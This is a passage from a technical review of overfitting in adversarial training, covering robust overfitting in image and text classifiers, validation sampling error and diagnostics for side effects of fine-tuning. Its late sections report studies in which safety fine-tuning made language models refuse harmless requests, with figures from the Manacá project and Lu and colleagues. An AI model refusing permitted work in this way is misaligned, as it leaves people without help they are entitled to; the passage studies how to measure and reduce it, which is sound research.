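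Validation loss can rise while accuracy barely changes. In *Experimental Analysis of Neural Network-Based Image Classification on the CIFAR-10 Dataset* (2026), a classifier trained on small photographs reached its lowest validation loss after roughly four to six passes through the training set. The loss then rose to 1.13, while accuracy fell only from 74.77% after the sixth pass to 73.60% after the ninth.

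*Switchcraft* (2026) reports an even clearer case from a small language model trained to choose which AI model should handle a request. Validation loss was lowest after four or five passes through the training data and then rose. The F1 score, which combines the rates of missed and false positives, kept improving slightly until it levelled off between passes 7 and 12. This pattern held on average over 20 runs with different random seeds, so it was not due to chance in a single run.

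If this explanation holds for the 2023 experiment, the model trained on 500 attacks should have had a higher loss on held-out attacks than the one trained on 30,000, despite similar accuracy. Freeman and colleagues do not report held-out loss for any of the four dataset sizes. They could have measured it, since they compared the probabilities of right and wrong answers when testing the attack that repeats a false equation.

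The effect may be weaker in their runs because they used a reward of 0 or 1, which gives little further signal to a model that nearly always answers correctly. The image classifier and the request router learned from a loss that keeps falling as confidence rises, even when every answer is correct. Hidden changes in confidence would also explain only why overfitting did not show up in accuracy, not why 500 attacks were enough to reach high accuracy.

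### Sampling error in the validation set

A validation score is an estimate from a finite sample of attacks. If the measured accuracy is $p$ on $N$ independent attacks, the usual 95% margin of error is about

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{N}}.$$

At 95% accuracy on 80 attacks, the margin of error is 4.8 percentage points, so the almost 4-point benefit in the example with rare patterns could easily go undetected.

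The figure of 80 test items is inferred from the scores in the 2023 comparison of training settings, most of which are exact multiples of 1/80, such as 96.25% and 93.75%. The size study may have used a larger validation set.

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends calculating standard errors this way, which relies on the central limit theorem. *Position* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) objects that the resulting confidence intervals are usually too narrow for small tests. In its simulations with 100 questions, intervals that should have contained the true accuracy 95% of the time did so only 92.5% of the time. The formula fails when a model gets every question right, because the margin of error becomes zero.

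Bowyer and colleagues recommend Bayesian intervals or the Wilson interval. For 76 correct answers out of 80, the Wilson interval runs from 87.8% to 98.0%, while the usual formula gives 90.2% to 99.8%. For 80 out of 80, the Wilson interval runs from 95.4% to 100%, while the usual formula gives an interval of zero width.

These calculations assume that the attacks are independent, which is doubtful when they come from one generator. Suppose the 80 attacks consist of 20 patterns with four variants each, and the model either resists or fails all four variants of a pattern. The test then contains only 20 independent results, and the usual margin of error at 95% accuracy doubles to almost 10 points. The similarity between attacks that makes a small training set sufficient would also make the validation set less informative.

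Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, describes a model-selection error caused by a small test. One saved version of a search agent scored 66.7% on about 36 questions from TriviaQA, a trivia dataset, but 55.6% on 500. At an accuracy near 50%, the margin of error is about 16 points with 36 questions and 4.4 points with 500, so the small test could not reliably rank versions of similar quality.

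A researcher would need about 1,500 attacks per model to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 95% to 97% if each model were tested on a separate sample. Testing both models on the same attacks requires fewer, because the comparison then depends only on the attacks where their results differ. About 400 attacks would be enough if the better model resisted every attack that the other one did.

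Testing on more items does not remove the variation between training runs. Using a standard deviation of 5 points between random seeds, Verma calculates that a researcher needs about 16 runs per condition to detect a 5-point difference and about 99 to detect a 2-point difference.

Even with 80 attacks, a gap between 75% and 95% would have been obvious, so the 2023 result is good evidence against a very large benefit from more data. It is weak evidence against a benefit of a few points, because sampling error could hide a difference that small.

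### The cost of a larger held-out set

When data is scarce, every example kept for validation is one fewer for training. *Enhancing Adversarial Training via Reweighting Optimization Trajectory* (2023) measures the effect of this reduction in training data on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs. Its method saves past changes to a classifier's weights and uses held-out images to decide how much of each change to keep.

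As the held-out set grew, robust accuracy fell steadily:

| Held-out images | Robust accuracy | Accuracy on unaltered images |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 55.83% | 83.97% |
| 2,000 | 55.56% | 84.30% |
| 4,000 | 55.10% | 83.90% |
| 8,000 | 54.58% | 84.17% |

The researchers suspect that the smaller training set caused the decline. Holding out more of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images reduced the number left for training from 49,000 to 42,000. The 1.25-point loss is small but larger than the standard deviation between their runs, which was at most 0.3 points. Accuracy on unaltered images showed no clear trend.

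Freeman and colleagues did not face this trade-off. Their four training sets contained 40,500 attacks in total, so at least 9,500 of the 50,000 they had generated were not used for training. Testing on 9,500 independent attacks would have taken more computing time, but it would have reduced the margin of error at 95% accuracy to about 0.4 percentage points.

### Tasks where more data helps

On broader tasks, held-out robustness does rise with more training data, as in the CIFAR-10 result above and in language models trained on more varied attacks.

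The two kinds of result are compatible if the benefit of more data depends on what the smallest training set lacks. Held-out accuracy should stay flat if that set already covers nearly all the patterns in the held-out attacks and the model already has the skills to answer correctly. Otherwise, accuracy should rise if more examples add missing patterns or teach missing skills. One-digit addition with a single style of misleading argument plausibly meets both conditions at 500 examples, but an image classifier trained from scratch does not, because it must learn what the objects look like as well as how to recognise them under attack.

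Smaller training sets could help separate these two conditions. In the example with 50 equally common patterns, a training set of 100 attacks would lack the patterns used in about 13% of new attacks, and a set of 10 would lack those used in about 82%. If coverage explains the flat result, held-out accuracy should fall sharply somewhere below 500 attacks. If 10 attacks worked almost as well as 500, an existing ability would be the better explanation, because 10 attacks could hardly cover the generator's patterns.

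## Robust overfitting in image and text classifiers

Held-out accuracy gave no sign of overfitting in adversarial arithmetic, but in image classifiers it often drops late in training, a pattern known as robust overfitting. Research on this drop has also separated the effect of the number of training examples from the effect of which examples are used.

### The decline after the first learning-rate cut

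When Rice and colleagues documented robust overfitting in 2020, developers of ordinary image classifiers commonly trained for as long as possible, because error on new images tended to keep falling even after the network fitted its training images perfectly.

Rice and colleagues repeated a well-known adversarial training run on CIFAR-10 and cut the learning rate after 100 and 150 passes through the training set. The attacker could change each pixel value by up to 8/255 of its full range. Robust error on the test images reached its lowest point, 43.2%, shortly after the first cut, then rose to 51.4% by the end of training.

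The same thing happened on SVHN (photographs of house numbers), CIFAR-100 (small photographs in 100 categories) and ImageNet (a much larger collection of photographs).

| Dataset | Largest change per pixel | Lowest robust error | Final robust error |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 8/255 | 39.0% | 45.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 43.2% | 51.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 71.9% | 78.6% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 62.7% | 85.5% |

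The final figures are averages over the last five passes. The ImageNet average is the least certain, because robust error still fluctuated by about 9 percentage points at that stage.

The abrupt cut in the learning rate was not the whole cause, because robust error also rose late in training with smoother schedules. It changed more gradually with those schedules, but its lowest value was higher. Wider networks reached higher peak robustness, but they also lost much of it when training continued.

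Robust overfitting differs from catastrophic overfitting, which occurs when developers train against a one-step attack to save computing time. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) reports a run in which robust accuracy against a ten-step attack fell from 45% to 0.5% in a single pass. The network still resisted the one-step attack, so the training scores looked normal. Robust overfitting is slower and appears even when the test and training attacks are the same. The researchers in the arithmetic experiment used "catastrophic overfitting" more loosely, for a late decline in most of their measurements.

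### Early stopping on robust accuracy

Using the version of the network saved near its peak robustness avoids most of the loss. Early stopping also changed how training methods compared. TRADES, a 2019 method that balances robustness against accuracy on unaltered images, had a reported robust error of 43.4% on CIFAR-10, which researchers typically saw as a substantial advance over plain adversarial training. Rice and colleagues stopped plain adversarial training early and reached 42.3% with the same network design and test attack. When they ran TRADES to the end, its robust error rose from 44.1% to 50.6%. Much of the apparent advance had therefore come from the choice of stopping point.

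These comparisons used the test images to choose when to stop, which makes the results look slightly too good. To avoid this, Rice and colleagues held out 1,000 training images and chose when to stop by attacking those instead. For a smaller network, the version chosen this way had a robust error of 46.9% on the test images, against 46.7% for the best version saved during training. A fairly small validation set was enough because the decline in robust accuracy was several percentage points.

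None of the usual remedies for overfitting did better on its own. Penalties on large weights left the final robust error at 53.0% or 55.2%, depending on the type of penalty. Masking part of each training image left it at 48.8%, and blending pairs of images left it at 49.1%.

### Hard examples and memorisation

Early stopping limits robust overfitting. One explanation for this overfitting is that the network first learns patterns that many images share, then memorises the images that do not fit them.

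In *On the Impact of Hard Adversarial Instances on Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2021) ranked CIFAR-10 images by difficulty, measured by their average loss under attack over a whole training run. They then adversarially trained networks on the 10,000 easiest, 10,000 random or the 10,000 hardest images. The network trained on easy images did not show robust overfitting, but the one trained on random images did. The network trained on hard images overfitted most severely and failed to become robust. Ordinary training on the hard images did not cause a similar failure.

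They also tracked the loss on images of different difficulty during a training run on the full dataset. It fell fastest on the easiest images early on and on the hardest images later, when robust error on the test images began to rise.

A simplified model suggests why hard examples matter more under attack. Liu and colleagues consider a linear classifier and data from several clusters. Cluster $k$ supplies a share $p_k$ of the data, and its two classes lie at a distance $r_k$ on either side of the centre, so a smaller $r_k$ makes them harder to separate. If the classifier trains only on cluster $l$, its expected robust error on data from all the clusters is

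$$R(r_l,\epsilon)=\sum_k p_k\,\Phi\big(r_k\,g(r_l)-\epsilon\big).$$

Here $\epsilon$ is the strength of the attack, $\Phi(x)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds $x$, and $g$ increases with $r_l$. Training on a harder cluster lowers $g(r_l)$ and so raises the error on every cluster. A stronger attack widens the difference between training on hard and easy data. The result assumes many more input dimensions than examples. It compares training on one cluster with training on another, so it does not describe a network trained on easy and hard examples together.

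Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested for memorisation more directly in *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness*. They trained one network on all 50,000 CIFAR-10 images and another without the 5,000 hardest. Robust accuracy on those 5,000 images was up to 100% in the first network and 0% in the second. A network trained without the 5,000 easiest images still did well on them. The 0% is partly due to the researchers choosing images that networks often got wrong during training. But the contrast shows that the first network fitted the hard images without learning anything that would have helped it recognise them unseen.

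Removing the 10,000 hardest images raised robust accuracy on the test set from 51.80% to 53.36%, but it lowered accuracy on unaltered images from 87.19% to 84.70%. Removing the 10,000 easiest images instead lowered robust accuracy to 49.71%.

### Poor data or a limited network

Hard examples may be hard because something is wrong with them. Dong, Liu and Shang (2021), in *Data Quality Matters For Adversarial Training*, define the quality of an image $x$ as the share of passes after which the network classifies it correctly under attack:

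$$s(x)=\frac{1}{T}\,\big|\{t : f_t(x+\delta)=y\}\big|.$$

$T$ is the number of passes, $f_t$ the network after pass $t$, $\delta$ the attacker's change and $y$ the correct label. This measure is close to the difficulty measures above, so "low quality" and "hard" largely describe the same images. Many of these images look ambiguous or match their labels poorly, and people can struggle to identify them after an attack. Dong and colleagues inspected such images and concluded that wrong labels alone do not account for them.

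Other evidence suggests that the network's limits also matter. In *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation*, Lee and Chung (2026) trained 60 networks of each of four designs, using six training methods and ten random seeds, and examined each network at its peak robust accuracy. They call an image unlearnable for a design if all 60 networks misclassified it under attack. The small MobileNet-V2 had 8,979 unlearnable images, ResNet-18 had 5,217 and the largest network had 1,559. Larger networks could learn most of the images that MobileNet-V2 could not, so most of those images were not simply mislabelled.

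Dong and colleagues found that the ranking of images by quality was similar across network designs. The two findings are compatible if the same images tend to be harder for all networks, but some networks can learn more of those images than others.

Lee and Chung then built training sets in which they replaced up to 20% of the learnable images with unlearnable ones. ResNet-18 overfitted more severely as they replaced more images. Dataset size could not have caused the difference, because every set had the same number of images.

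In their mathematical model, a simple two-layer network first learns a pattern that identifies the learnable examples, which then produce little loss and hardly change the weights. The network cannot represent the pattern that identifies the unlearnable examples, so they continue to produce a large loss. It can only reduce this loss by memorising random details of individual examples, and an attacker can then exploit its sensitivity to those details on new inputs. If the training set contains no unlearnable examples, robust error on new learnable examples approaches zero, but if it contains even a small number, the error stays near 50% or higher, which is no better than guessing between two classes. This may explain why wider networks still overfit, although fewer images are unlearnable for them.

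### Attacks that have become too weak

Yu, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Robust Overfitting of Adversarial Training and Beyond*, suggest that continued training on easy attacks causes robust overfitting. As a network becomes more robust, an attack of fixed strength becomes too weak to challenge it on some images.

Yu and colleagues tested this by removing images according to their current loss. Robust overfitting disappeared when they left out small-loss images from the start of training, but remained when they removed large-loss images at the hundredth pass, just before the decline usually begins. They note that this contradicts the view that memorising large-loss examples causes robust overfitting.

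The groups may disagree partly because they measure the loss at different times. Yu and colleagues found that most of the harm came from images whose loss was larger before the learning-rate cut and small after it, while images whose loss was always small mattered less. The loss of a hard image that the network memorises late in training would also fall this way. Removing the image once its loss is small would prevent further memorisation, which fits both accounts.

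This does not explain why removing large-loss images at the hundredth pass failed, because Lee and colleagues also removed hard images after 100 passes in one experiment, and robust accuracy improved. They chose images by how often the network had misclassified them during training, while Yu and colleagues used the loss at a single moment, which may not reliably show which images stay hard.

### Features shared between classes

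*Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (Wei, Guo and Wang, 2025) examines what a network loses as it overfits. It compares the internal features that the network uses for different classes. Classes can share features, such as wheels, which help to identify both cars and trucks.

In Wei and colleagues' CIFAR-10 run, robust accuracy peaked after 108 of 200 passes through the training data. The network relied increasingly on features shared between classes until then, but much less by the end. Wei and colleagues argue that the training labels explain this change. A picture of a car is labelled "car" with 100% probability, so any evidence that also favours "truck" adds to the loss. The network can reduce its training loss further by ignoring wheels, but wheels would have helped it rule out birds and frogs under attack.

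This could occur alongside memorisation, since both reduce the loss on the training images but worsen performance on new ones. The use of shared features and robust accuracy fall together in the measurements, but this correlation alone does not establish which change causes the other.

### Removing images at random or by quality

Dong and colleagues' main experiment is the most directly relevant to dataset size. They removed increasing fractions of a training set, either at random or starting with the lowest-quality images, and trained a new network on the remaining data.

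When researchers removed training images at random, robust overfitting was usually prominent at every dataset size they tested. On CIFAR-10, it disappeared when they selected images for removal by quality and removed about 30% of them in plain adversarial training, or about 50% in TRADES. Training on a smaller set therefore reduced overfitting, but only when the researchers chose carefully which images to remove.

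Dataset size still affected the network's peak robust accuracy, which fell rapidly as random images were removed. By contrast, removing the worst 40% of CIFAR-10, 60% of CIFAR-100 or 50% of Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, lowered the peak by less than 1 percentage point in plain adversarial training. Removing a smaller share of the worst CIFAR-10 images even raised it.

More training data is usually expected to reduce overfitting because the quirks of individual examples average out and become harder to fit all at once. This assumes that the network runs out of capacity to memorise. A network that can memorise the hard images in a set of 50,000 can also memorise those in a random half of it. If 30% of the images are low quality, random halving cuts their number from 15,000 to 7,500 but leaves their share at 30%. Removing all 15,000 instead leaves 35,000 images, none of which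 drive the late decline.

Comparing datasets by size alone can therefore mislead. Adding harder examples may worsen overfitting because of their difficulty rather than their number, and removing unclear examples first may make it look as if less data is better. A fair test changes either the number of examples or the mix and keeps the other the same. Researchers also need to report peak robust accuracy separately from the later drop, since removing examples at random lowered the peak without ending the drop.

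A large enough increase in data might still end robust overfitting, because Dong and colleagues only made existing datasets smaller. Rice and colleagues added 500,000 images, ten times the size of CIFAR-10's training set, and labeled them with an ordinary classifier. Robust error then fluctuated by about 4 points late in training but showed no severe steady rise. Stopping at a good moment gave a robust error of 40.2%, the only clear improvement on early stopping alone. However, the added images changed the training set's composition as well as its size, so the experiment does not show which mattered. Later studies have trained on millions of synthetic images and made larger gains.

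Hard images can also be useful if training stops early enough. Liu and colleagues added images from easiest to hardest and found that more data improved robustness only with early stopping. This makes limiting how closely the network fits the hard images more attractive than removing them permanently.

### Fine-tuning image models

Fine-tuning is one way to limit robust overfitting, because it can be short. In *A Simple Fine-tuning Is All You Need*, Jeddi, Shafiee and Wong (2020) started with networks trained only on unaltered images and fine-tuned them on attacked images for ten passes. The learning rate started low, rose gradually and then fell quickly.

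On CIFAR-10, their network reached a robust accuracy of 51.7%, compared with 45.84% for a published network of similar design trained adversarially from scratch. Fine-tuning took 486 minutes instead of 5,418. But Rice and colleagues' early-stopped network, which had the same design as the fine-tuned one, reached 57.7% against an attack with the same number of steps and the same limit on how much each pixel could change. The gain over training from scratch may therefore largely reflect the older network's loss of robustness late in training. On ImageNet, the fine-tuned network was slightly less robust than one trained adversarially from scratch (43.0% against 45.0%), but more accurate on unaltered images.

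Even short fine-tuning can overfit. Jeddi and colleagues started each run from the same trained network and varied how long the learning rate stayed at each level. Keeping it at each level longer made the network more resistant to attacks on its training images but less resistant to attacks on new ones.

More training data before fine-tuning also improved robust accuracy, a benefit not reflected in the number of attacked examples. Adding 500,000 images to the ordinary training, but not to the fine-tuning, raised robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 51.7% to 52.8%. On ImageNet, starting from a network trained on about a billion images raised it from 43.0% to 50.5%.

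Liu and colleagues used additional images to adversarially fine-tune a network that was already robust. The network's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 against AutoAttack, a widely used combination of strong attacks, rose from 52.01% to 54.11% after one pass and 55.49% after five. Performance then began to decline, so training still had to be stopped early despite the new data. When they gave hard images less weight and rewarded similar outputs on attacked and unaltered versions of an image, robust accuracy after five passes was 56.99%.

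Fine-tuning can also overfit a model to the subject matter of its training set. This is a particular concern for models such as CLIP, which learn from captioned images and can then classify many kinds of picture without further training. *Pre-trained Model Guided Fine-Tuning for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness* (2024) reports that adversarial fine-tuning moved CLIP's weights further from their original values than ordinary fine-tuning did, and links this to worse generalisation.

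*What Makes VLMs Robust?* (2026) examines which parts of the model cause the problem by transferring layers step by step from two models adversarially fine-tuned on ImageNet into the original model. Both ordinary and robust accuracy on pictures of flowers, food and cars fell as the middle and deep layers were transferred. Testing on held-out ImageNet pictures could not have revealed this drop, because they show the same kinds of object as the training set.

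### Pretrained text classifiers

In *Exploring Robust Overfitting for Pre-trained Language Models*, Zhu and Rao (2023) looked for robust overfitting in classifiers built on BERT and DeBERTa, language models pretrained on large amounts of text. The tasks included judging whether a sentence from a film review was positive or negative and sorting news articles by topic. The attacks slightly shifted the numbers that represent the words inside the model but left the words themselves unchanged.

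Zhu and Rao trained BERT on the film reviews for up to 100 passes with each of three adversarial training methods. The loss on attacked training examples fell to almost zero within a few passes, but the loss on attacked test examples rose from the beginning. There was no early improvement like that seen in image classifiers, perhaps because the pretrained model fitted the training set so quickly.

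Zhu and Rao attribute this to memorisation. When they attacked the training examples again from new random starting points, the model still resisted most attacks. Its resistance fell sharply when the attacks ran for more than the ten steps used in training. The model had thus adapted closely to the strength of the training attack as well as to the examples.

Their main evidence is the rising loss, which is weaker than a drop in robust accuracy, since loss can rise while accuracy holds steady.

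Common remedies again did little. Penalising large weights did not stop the rise in loss. Dropout, which disables random parts of the network during training, stopped it only when it disabled at least 70% of them, and robust accuracy was then poor. What worked was flooding, a method that sets a floor $b$ on the training loss. If $J_0$ is the ordinary loss, the model instead minimises

$$J=|J_0-b|+b.$$

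Above the floor, $J$ equals $J_0$ and training proceeds as usual. Below it, reducing $J$ means increasing $J_0$, so the next update raises the loss again. With a floor of 0.1, the loss on attacked test examples stayed low and robust accuracy improved. At higher floors, training accuracy did not reach 100%, as expected if flooding prevents memorisation. But flooding's success fits Yu and colleagues' account equally well, since they also stopped robust overfitting in image classifiers by raising the loss on examples that had become too easy.

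The benefit did not always extend to attacks that replace words. The table shows robust accuracy against one such attack, TextFooler, which substitutes words of similar meaning.

| Task and training method | Without flooding | With flooding |
|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, FreeLB | 8.94% | 11.93% |
| Film reviews, TAVAT | 14.56% | 11.24% |
| Film reviews, InfoBERT | 6.31% | 6.77% |
| News topics, FreeLB | 26.0% | 26.6% |
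| News topics, TAVAT | 25.6% | 21.1% |
| News topics, InfoBERT | 27.5% | 29.5% |

Flooding helped two of the methods and hurt TAVAT on both tasks. In every case, most of the attacks still succeeded. Reducing overfitting to one kind of attack therefore did not reliably protect the classifiers against another.

### Remedies in 2025 and 2026

Recent work partly explains why softer training targets help. In distillation, a student network learns to match the probabilities that a teacher network assigns to each class. Wei and colleagues found that a student trained this way keeps more of the features that classes share. For a picture of a car, the teacher may assign some probability to "truck", which makes the student less likely to learn to ignore the wheels.

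Lee and Chung found that, in distillation, more robust teachers tended to produce less robust students. A robust teacher is often confident about images that the student cannot learn, which leads the student to memorise them. Lee and Chung compared a confident teacher with an uncertain one across five distillation methods. The student's robust accuracy fell from its peak by an average of 7.23 points with the confident teacher and 0.53 points with the uncertain one. Final robust accuracy against AutoAttack was 40.68% with the confident teacher and 50.59% with the uncertain one. The two teachers differed in other ways, but across a wider set of teachers, uncertain ones also tended to produce more robust students.

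Lee and colleagues use no teacher model and instead lower the target probability of the correct class in proportion to the difficulty of the image. The network can still learn from hard images, but training puts less pressure on it to memorise their labels. They report that this improved robustness across several datasets and training methods.

*When Muon Optimizer Meets Adversarial Training* (2026) tests Muon, a newer rule for computing weight updates, against several types of attack at once. After 10 to 15 passes on CIFAR-10, robust accuracy was about 40% to 44% with Muon and 25% to 35% with SGD, an older rule. Despite this faster progress, several Muon runs overfitted later, and the paper recommends early stopping based on robust validation accuracy.

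Using accuracy on unaltered data to decide when to stop training may mean stopping too late for the best robustness. *On damage of interpolation to adversarial robustness in regression* (2026) finds that in simulations of regression, where a model predicts a number instead of a class, the best stopping point for robustness can come considerably earlier than the point of lowest error on unaltered data.

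## Side effects as early signs of overfitting

Robust overfitting in image classifiers lowers robust accuracy on held-out images, so developers can detect it by attacking those images. In the adversarial arithmetic experiment, scores on other tasks, such as copying, fell while held-out accuracy was still rising. These drops could be an early sign of overfitting, but they could also have causes unrelated to training set size.

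### What a falling score can mean

The model may be memorising details of individual attacks in its training data, and the weight changes that store these details also disturb its behaviour on other inputs.

The model may instead be specialising in the trained task. In that case, it still has its other abilities but applies the trained behaviour too widely, for instance by giving a bare number when the prompt calls for a sentence.

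Or it may be forgetting an older ability, in which case it fails even when the prompt makes the task unmistakable.

Only memorisation depends on a limited sample. Specialisation and forgetting could both happen even with an endless supply of new attacks, because nothing in the training rewards the model for keeping its other behaviour.

Varying the dataset size can separate memorisation from the effects of the task and the number of updates. The developer trains copies of a model on smaller and larger sets from the same source, with the same settings and number of updates, and records when each diagnostic falls. If the fall comes later with more examples, the particular examples matter, but if it comes at the same point, the task or the number of updates is responsible. A larger set also repeats each example less often, so any harm from repetition will look like an effect of the particular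 examples.

By this test, the 2023 result was mixed. The larger training set delayed the drop in copying but did not prevent it, which suggests that the particular attacks contributed to the drop but were probably not its only cause.

Changing the prompt helps distinguish specialisation from forgetting. PaLM2-S* could still copy when the prompt gave more examples, so specialisation describes its drop better than forgetting.

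### Loss on training and held-out attacks

The most direct check for memorisation is to compare average loss on the training attacks with that on held-out attacks. The gap can widen while accuracy stays level but, like held-out accuracy, it does not reveal overfitting to patterns that the two sets share.

*Don't stop me now* (Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues, 2026) notes that a few extremely large losses can raise the mean on their own, so it helps to look at the spread of losses too.

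Developers usually calculate a language model's loss on text they supply, so the loss may be a poor guide to the text the model writes itself. In *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2*, Menezes, Cardoso and Porto (2026) trained a small Brazilian Portuguese model to prefer refusals over harmful replies. They used direct preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour one given reply over another. By the end, the model ranked the refusal higher in nearly every training pair, but when it wrote its own replies to 16 new harmful requests, it refused none of them. Training had changed the relative probability of two complete replies without changing how the model began its own.

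Planted errors can also reveal memorisation. In *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries*, Jung and Szyller (2026) gave wrong labels to 1% or 5% of the CIFAR-10 training images before adversarial training. They then counted how many of these "canaries" the trained network assigned to the planted class. A network that had learned only general patterns should often predict a different class. The count somewhat overstates memorisation, though, because they chose images already close to the boundary with the wrong class.

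They also attacked the canaries that the network had learned, trying to restore the original label. With 1% canaries and standard adversarial training, this worked on 91.10% of them, while ordinary attacks of the same strength succeeded on 36.82% of correctly classified images. Adding canaries barely changed robust accuracy on the test set, so that measure gave little indication of these weak points. But a mislabelled picture of a cat still looks like a cat, so it should be easier to push back to its true class than to push an ordinary picture to a wrong one.

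### Tests of unrelated abilities

Developers check for forgetting by running the same benchmarks before and during training and comparing the scores. This can reveal damage only to abilities the benchmarks cover, and some abilities are much more fragile than others.

*Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) reports uneven side effects from ordinary fine-tuning, without attacks. After Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct was trained on 5,000 invented news articles, its score on difficult mathematics problems fell from 49.85% to 24.47%, and its score on following precise instructions fell from 80.70% to 65.83%. Its score on a broad collection of reasoning tasks fell only slightly, from 53.69% to 52.25%.

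The model declined most in the skills it had gained most recently. It had scored 27.42% in mathematics before its developers trained it to be an assistant, so fine-tuning had undone the entire gain from that training. Across seven benchmarks, the gain from assistant training correlated with the later loss at 0.83 for this model and at between 0.56 and 0.98 for three others. Tests of recently acquired skills are therefore more sensitive diagnostics than tests of general knowledge. This may be why a broad multiple-choice exam showed almost no change in the Llama model that had begun to refuse so many harmless prompts.

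### Over-refusal

*Discern Truth from Falsehood* (Lu, Xu et al., 2026) tracked over-refusal in three language models as they were fine-tuned on 20,000 ordinary instructions and 1,000 harmful prompts paired with refusals. Refusals of harmful and harmless-looking prompts rose together. By the end, the two larger models refused more than 90% of harmful prompts, but all three models also refused more than 20% of harmless-looking ones.

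Counting refusals can miss the start of this process, because a refusal may become much more likely without becoming the most likely reply. Lu and colleagues therefore also added up the probabilities of a fixed list of refusals. In the early and middle phases of training, this total reached about 10% for a request to describe how a hurricane forms. They plotted only one prompt of each kind, so this result may not be typical.

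Their explanation is that training on one prompt $x$ changes the response to another prompt $x'$ in proportion to a similarity $K(x',x)$:

$$\Delta P(\text{refusal}\mid x')\propto K(x',x).$$

The similarity is high when training on the two prompts would change the weights in similar ways. It was high between harmful and harmless-looking prompts throughout training, so learning to refuse harmful prompts also made the model more likely to refuse harmless-looking ones. This would happen even if the model memorised nothing, so over-refusal alone is a poor indicator of memorisation.

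A refusal rate also does not show whether the model has become more inclined to refuse in general or has learned one stock sentence. Akhondzadeh and colleagues distinguish these by measuring the probability of several sets of refusals that they supply. For each refusal, they average the log probability that the model gives to each token (a word or part of one), over at most the first 16 tokens, and subtract the same average for the starting model. A positive result means that the refusal has become more probable. Every set becomes more probable if the model is more inclined to refuse in general, but if it has learned one sentence, that wording becomes more probable while the others become less so.

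### The share of harmful examples in the Manacá project

The Manacá project shows how over-refusal can get worse when developers add safety data. Menezes and colleagues fine-tuned their 1.7-billion-parameter model on refusals of plain harmful requests (not jailbreaks), helpful answers to sensitive but legitimate requests, and general instructions. They then generated the refusal examples from 465 seed requests instead of 50, without changing the amount of general data.

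Over-refusal nearly doubled, to 50.0%, as the share of general data fell from about 49% to 10.6%. After the number of general examples rose from 200 to 1,700, which restored the original share, over-refusal fell to 23.5%. The model still wrongly refused some questions, such as how to help a friend in crisis. Adding more examples of that kind brought over-refusal down to 11.8%.

| Refusal examples | Helpful examples | General examples | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused |
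|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,539 | 145 | 200 | 100% | 50.0% |
| 1,539 | 145 | 1,700 | 87.5% | 23.5% |
| 1,539 | 280 | 1,700 | 93.8% | 11.8% |

These rates come from only 16 harmful and 34 harmless requests. The Wilson interval is 34% to 66% for the 50.0% rate and 12% to 40% for the 23.5% rate, so the size of the improvement is uncertain. In a larger test of the final version, the rates were 97.2% on 218 harmful requests and 9.2% on 184 harmless requests.

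In a more controlled follow-up, Menezes and colleagues kept the 1,539 refusals and 280 helpful examples fixed and varied only the share of general data. Over-refusal fell from 32.4% with 10% general data to 5.9% with 50%, then rose to 11.8% with 60%. The increase is only two more refusals among 34 prompts in a single training run, so it could easily be chance.

Every run in this experiment made three passes through its training set, so the model trained on the same refusals the same number of times. The run with 50% general data had about 80% more examples than the run with 10%, so it trained for longer, yet it led to less over-refusal. Neither memorised refusals nor longer training can easily explain that. The most likely cause is the balance of the data, which affects how far the model specialises in refusing.

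The set of 465 seeds also contained a far higher share of refusals than the set of 50, so comparing only these two sets can't establish that more safety data causes over-refusal.

### Accuracy on unseen attacks

A low final score on unseen attacks does not show whether resistance to them declined or never developed, so developers need to repeat the test during training. Testing once per pass through the training data may not be often enough. Li, Noirot Ferrand and colleagues, in *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning*, fine-tuned image models on unaltered pictures only, so robustness was a side effect. On Caltech256, a collection of pictures in 256 categories, robust accuracy rose to about 25% around update 400, then fell to about 10%. Ordinary accuracy reached about 90% within 1,000 updates. They tested every 50 updates early on, which let them catch the peak, and less often later.

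They also tested how well models recognised the same kinds of object in a different style, such as sketches instead of photographs. Those scores closely followed ordinary accuracy and did not show the same rise and fall. So a test on unfamiliar inputs can't replace a test on attacks, even though both are meant to show whether a model copes with something new.

### Divergence from the starting model

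The diagnostics above each cover a chosen set of tasks. A more general approach measures how much the model's outputs have changed, whether for better or worse. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If the starting model gives output $i$ with probability $P(i)$ and the fine-tuned model gives it with probability $Q(i)$, then

$$D_{\text{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_i P(i)\ln\frac{P(i)}{Q(i)}.$$

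It is zero if the two models assign the same probabilities and grows the more they differ. For long replies, researchers usually calculate it for each token and take the average.

Suppose the starting model answers a harmless request 90% of the time and refuses 10% of the time. After some fine-tuning, it answers 60% of the time and refuses 40%. The divergence is

$$0.9\ln\frac{0.9}{0.6}+0.1\ln\frac{0.1}{0.4}\approx 0.23.$$

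If the model always gives its most likely reply, it still answers, so an over-refusal test would show no change. KL divergence detects the shift earlier. If the probability of an answer later drops to 1%, the divergence rises to 3.82.

Divergence does not show whether a change is desirable. A model that goes from resisting an attack 10% of the time to 99% has the same divergence of 3.82, even though the training was meant to produce this change. Developers therefore learn more about side effects by measuring divergence on ordinary prompts, where it should stay close to zero.

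KL divergence also depends on direction. The version above, called forward KL, weights each output by its probability under the starting model, so it becomes large when the fine-tuned model rarely produces outputs that used to be common. Reverse KL swaps $P$ and $Q$, which would give 2.22 instead of 3.82 in the example.

### Whether KL divergence predicts forgetting

*RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) argues that forgetting depends on the fine-tuned model's KL divergence from the starting model, measured on the new task. If so, developers could estimate how much a model has forgotten without testing its old abilities.

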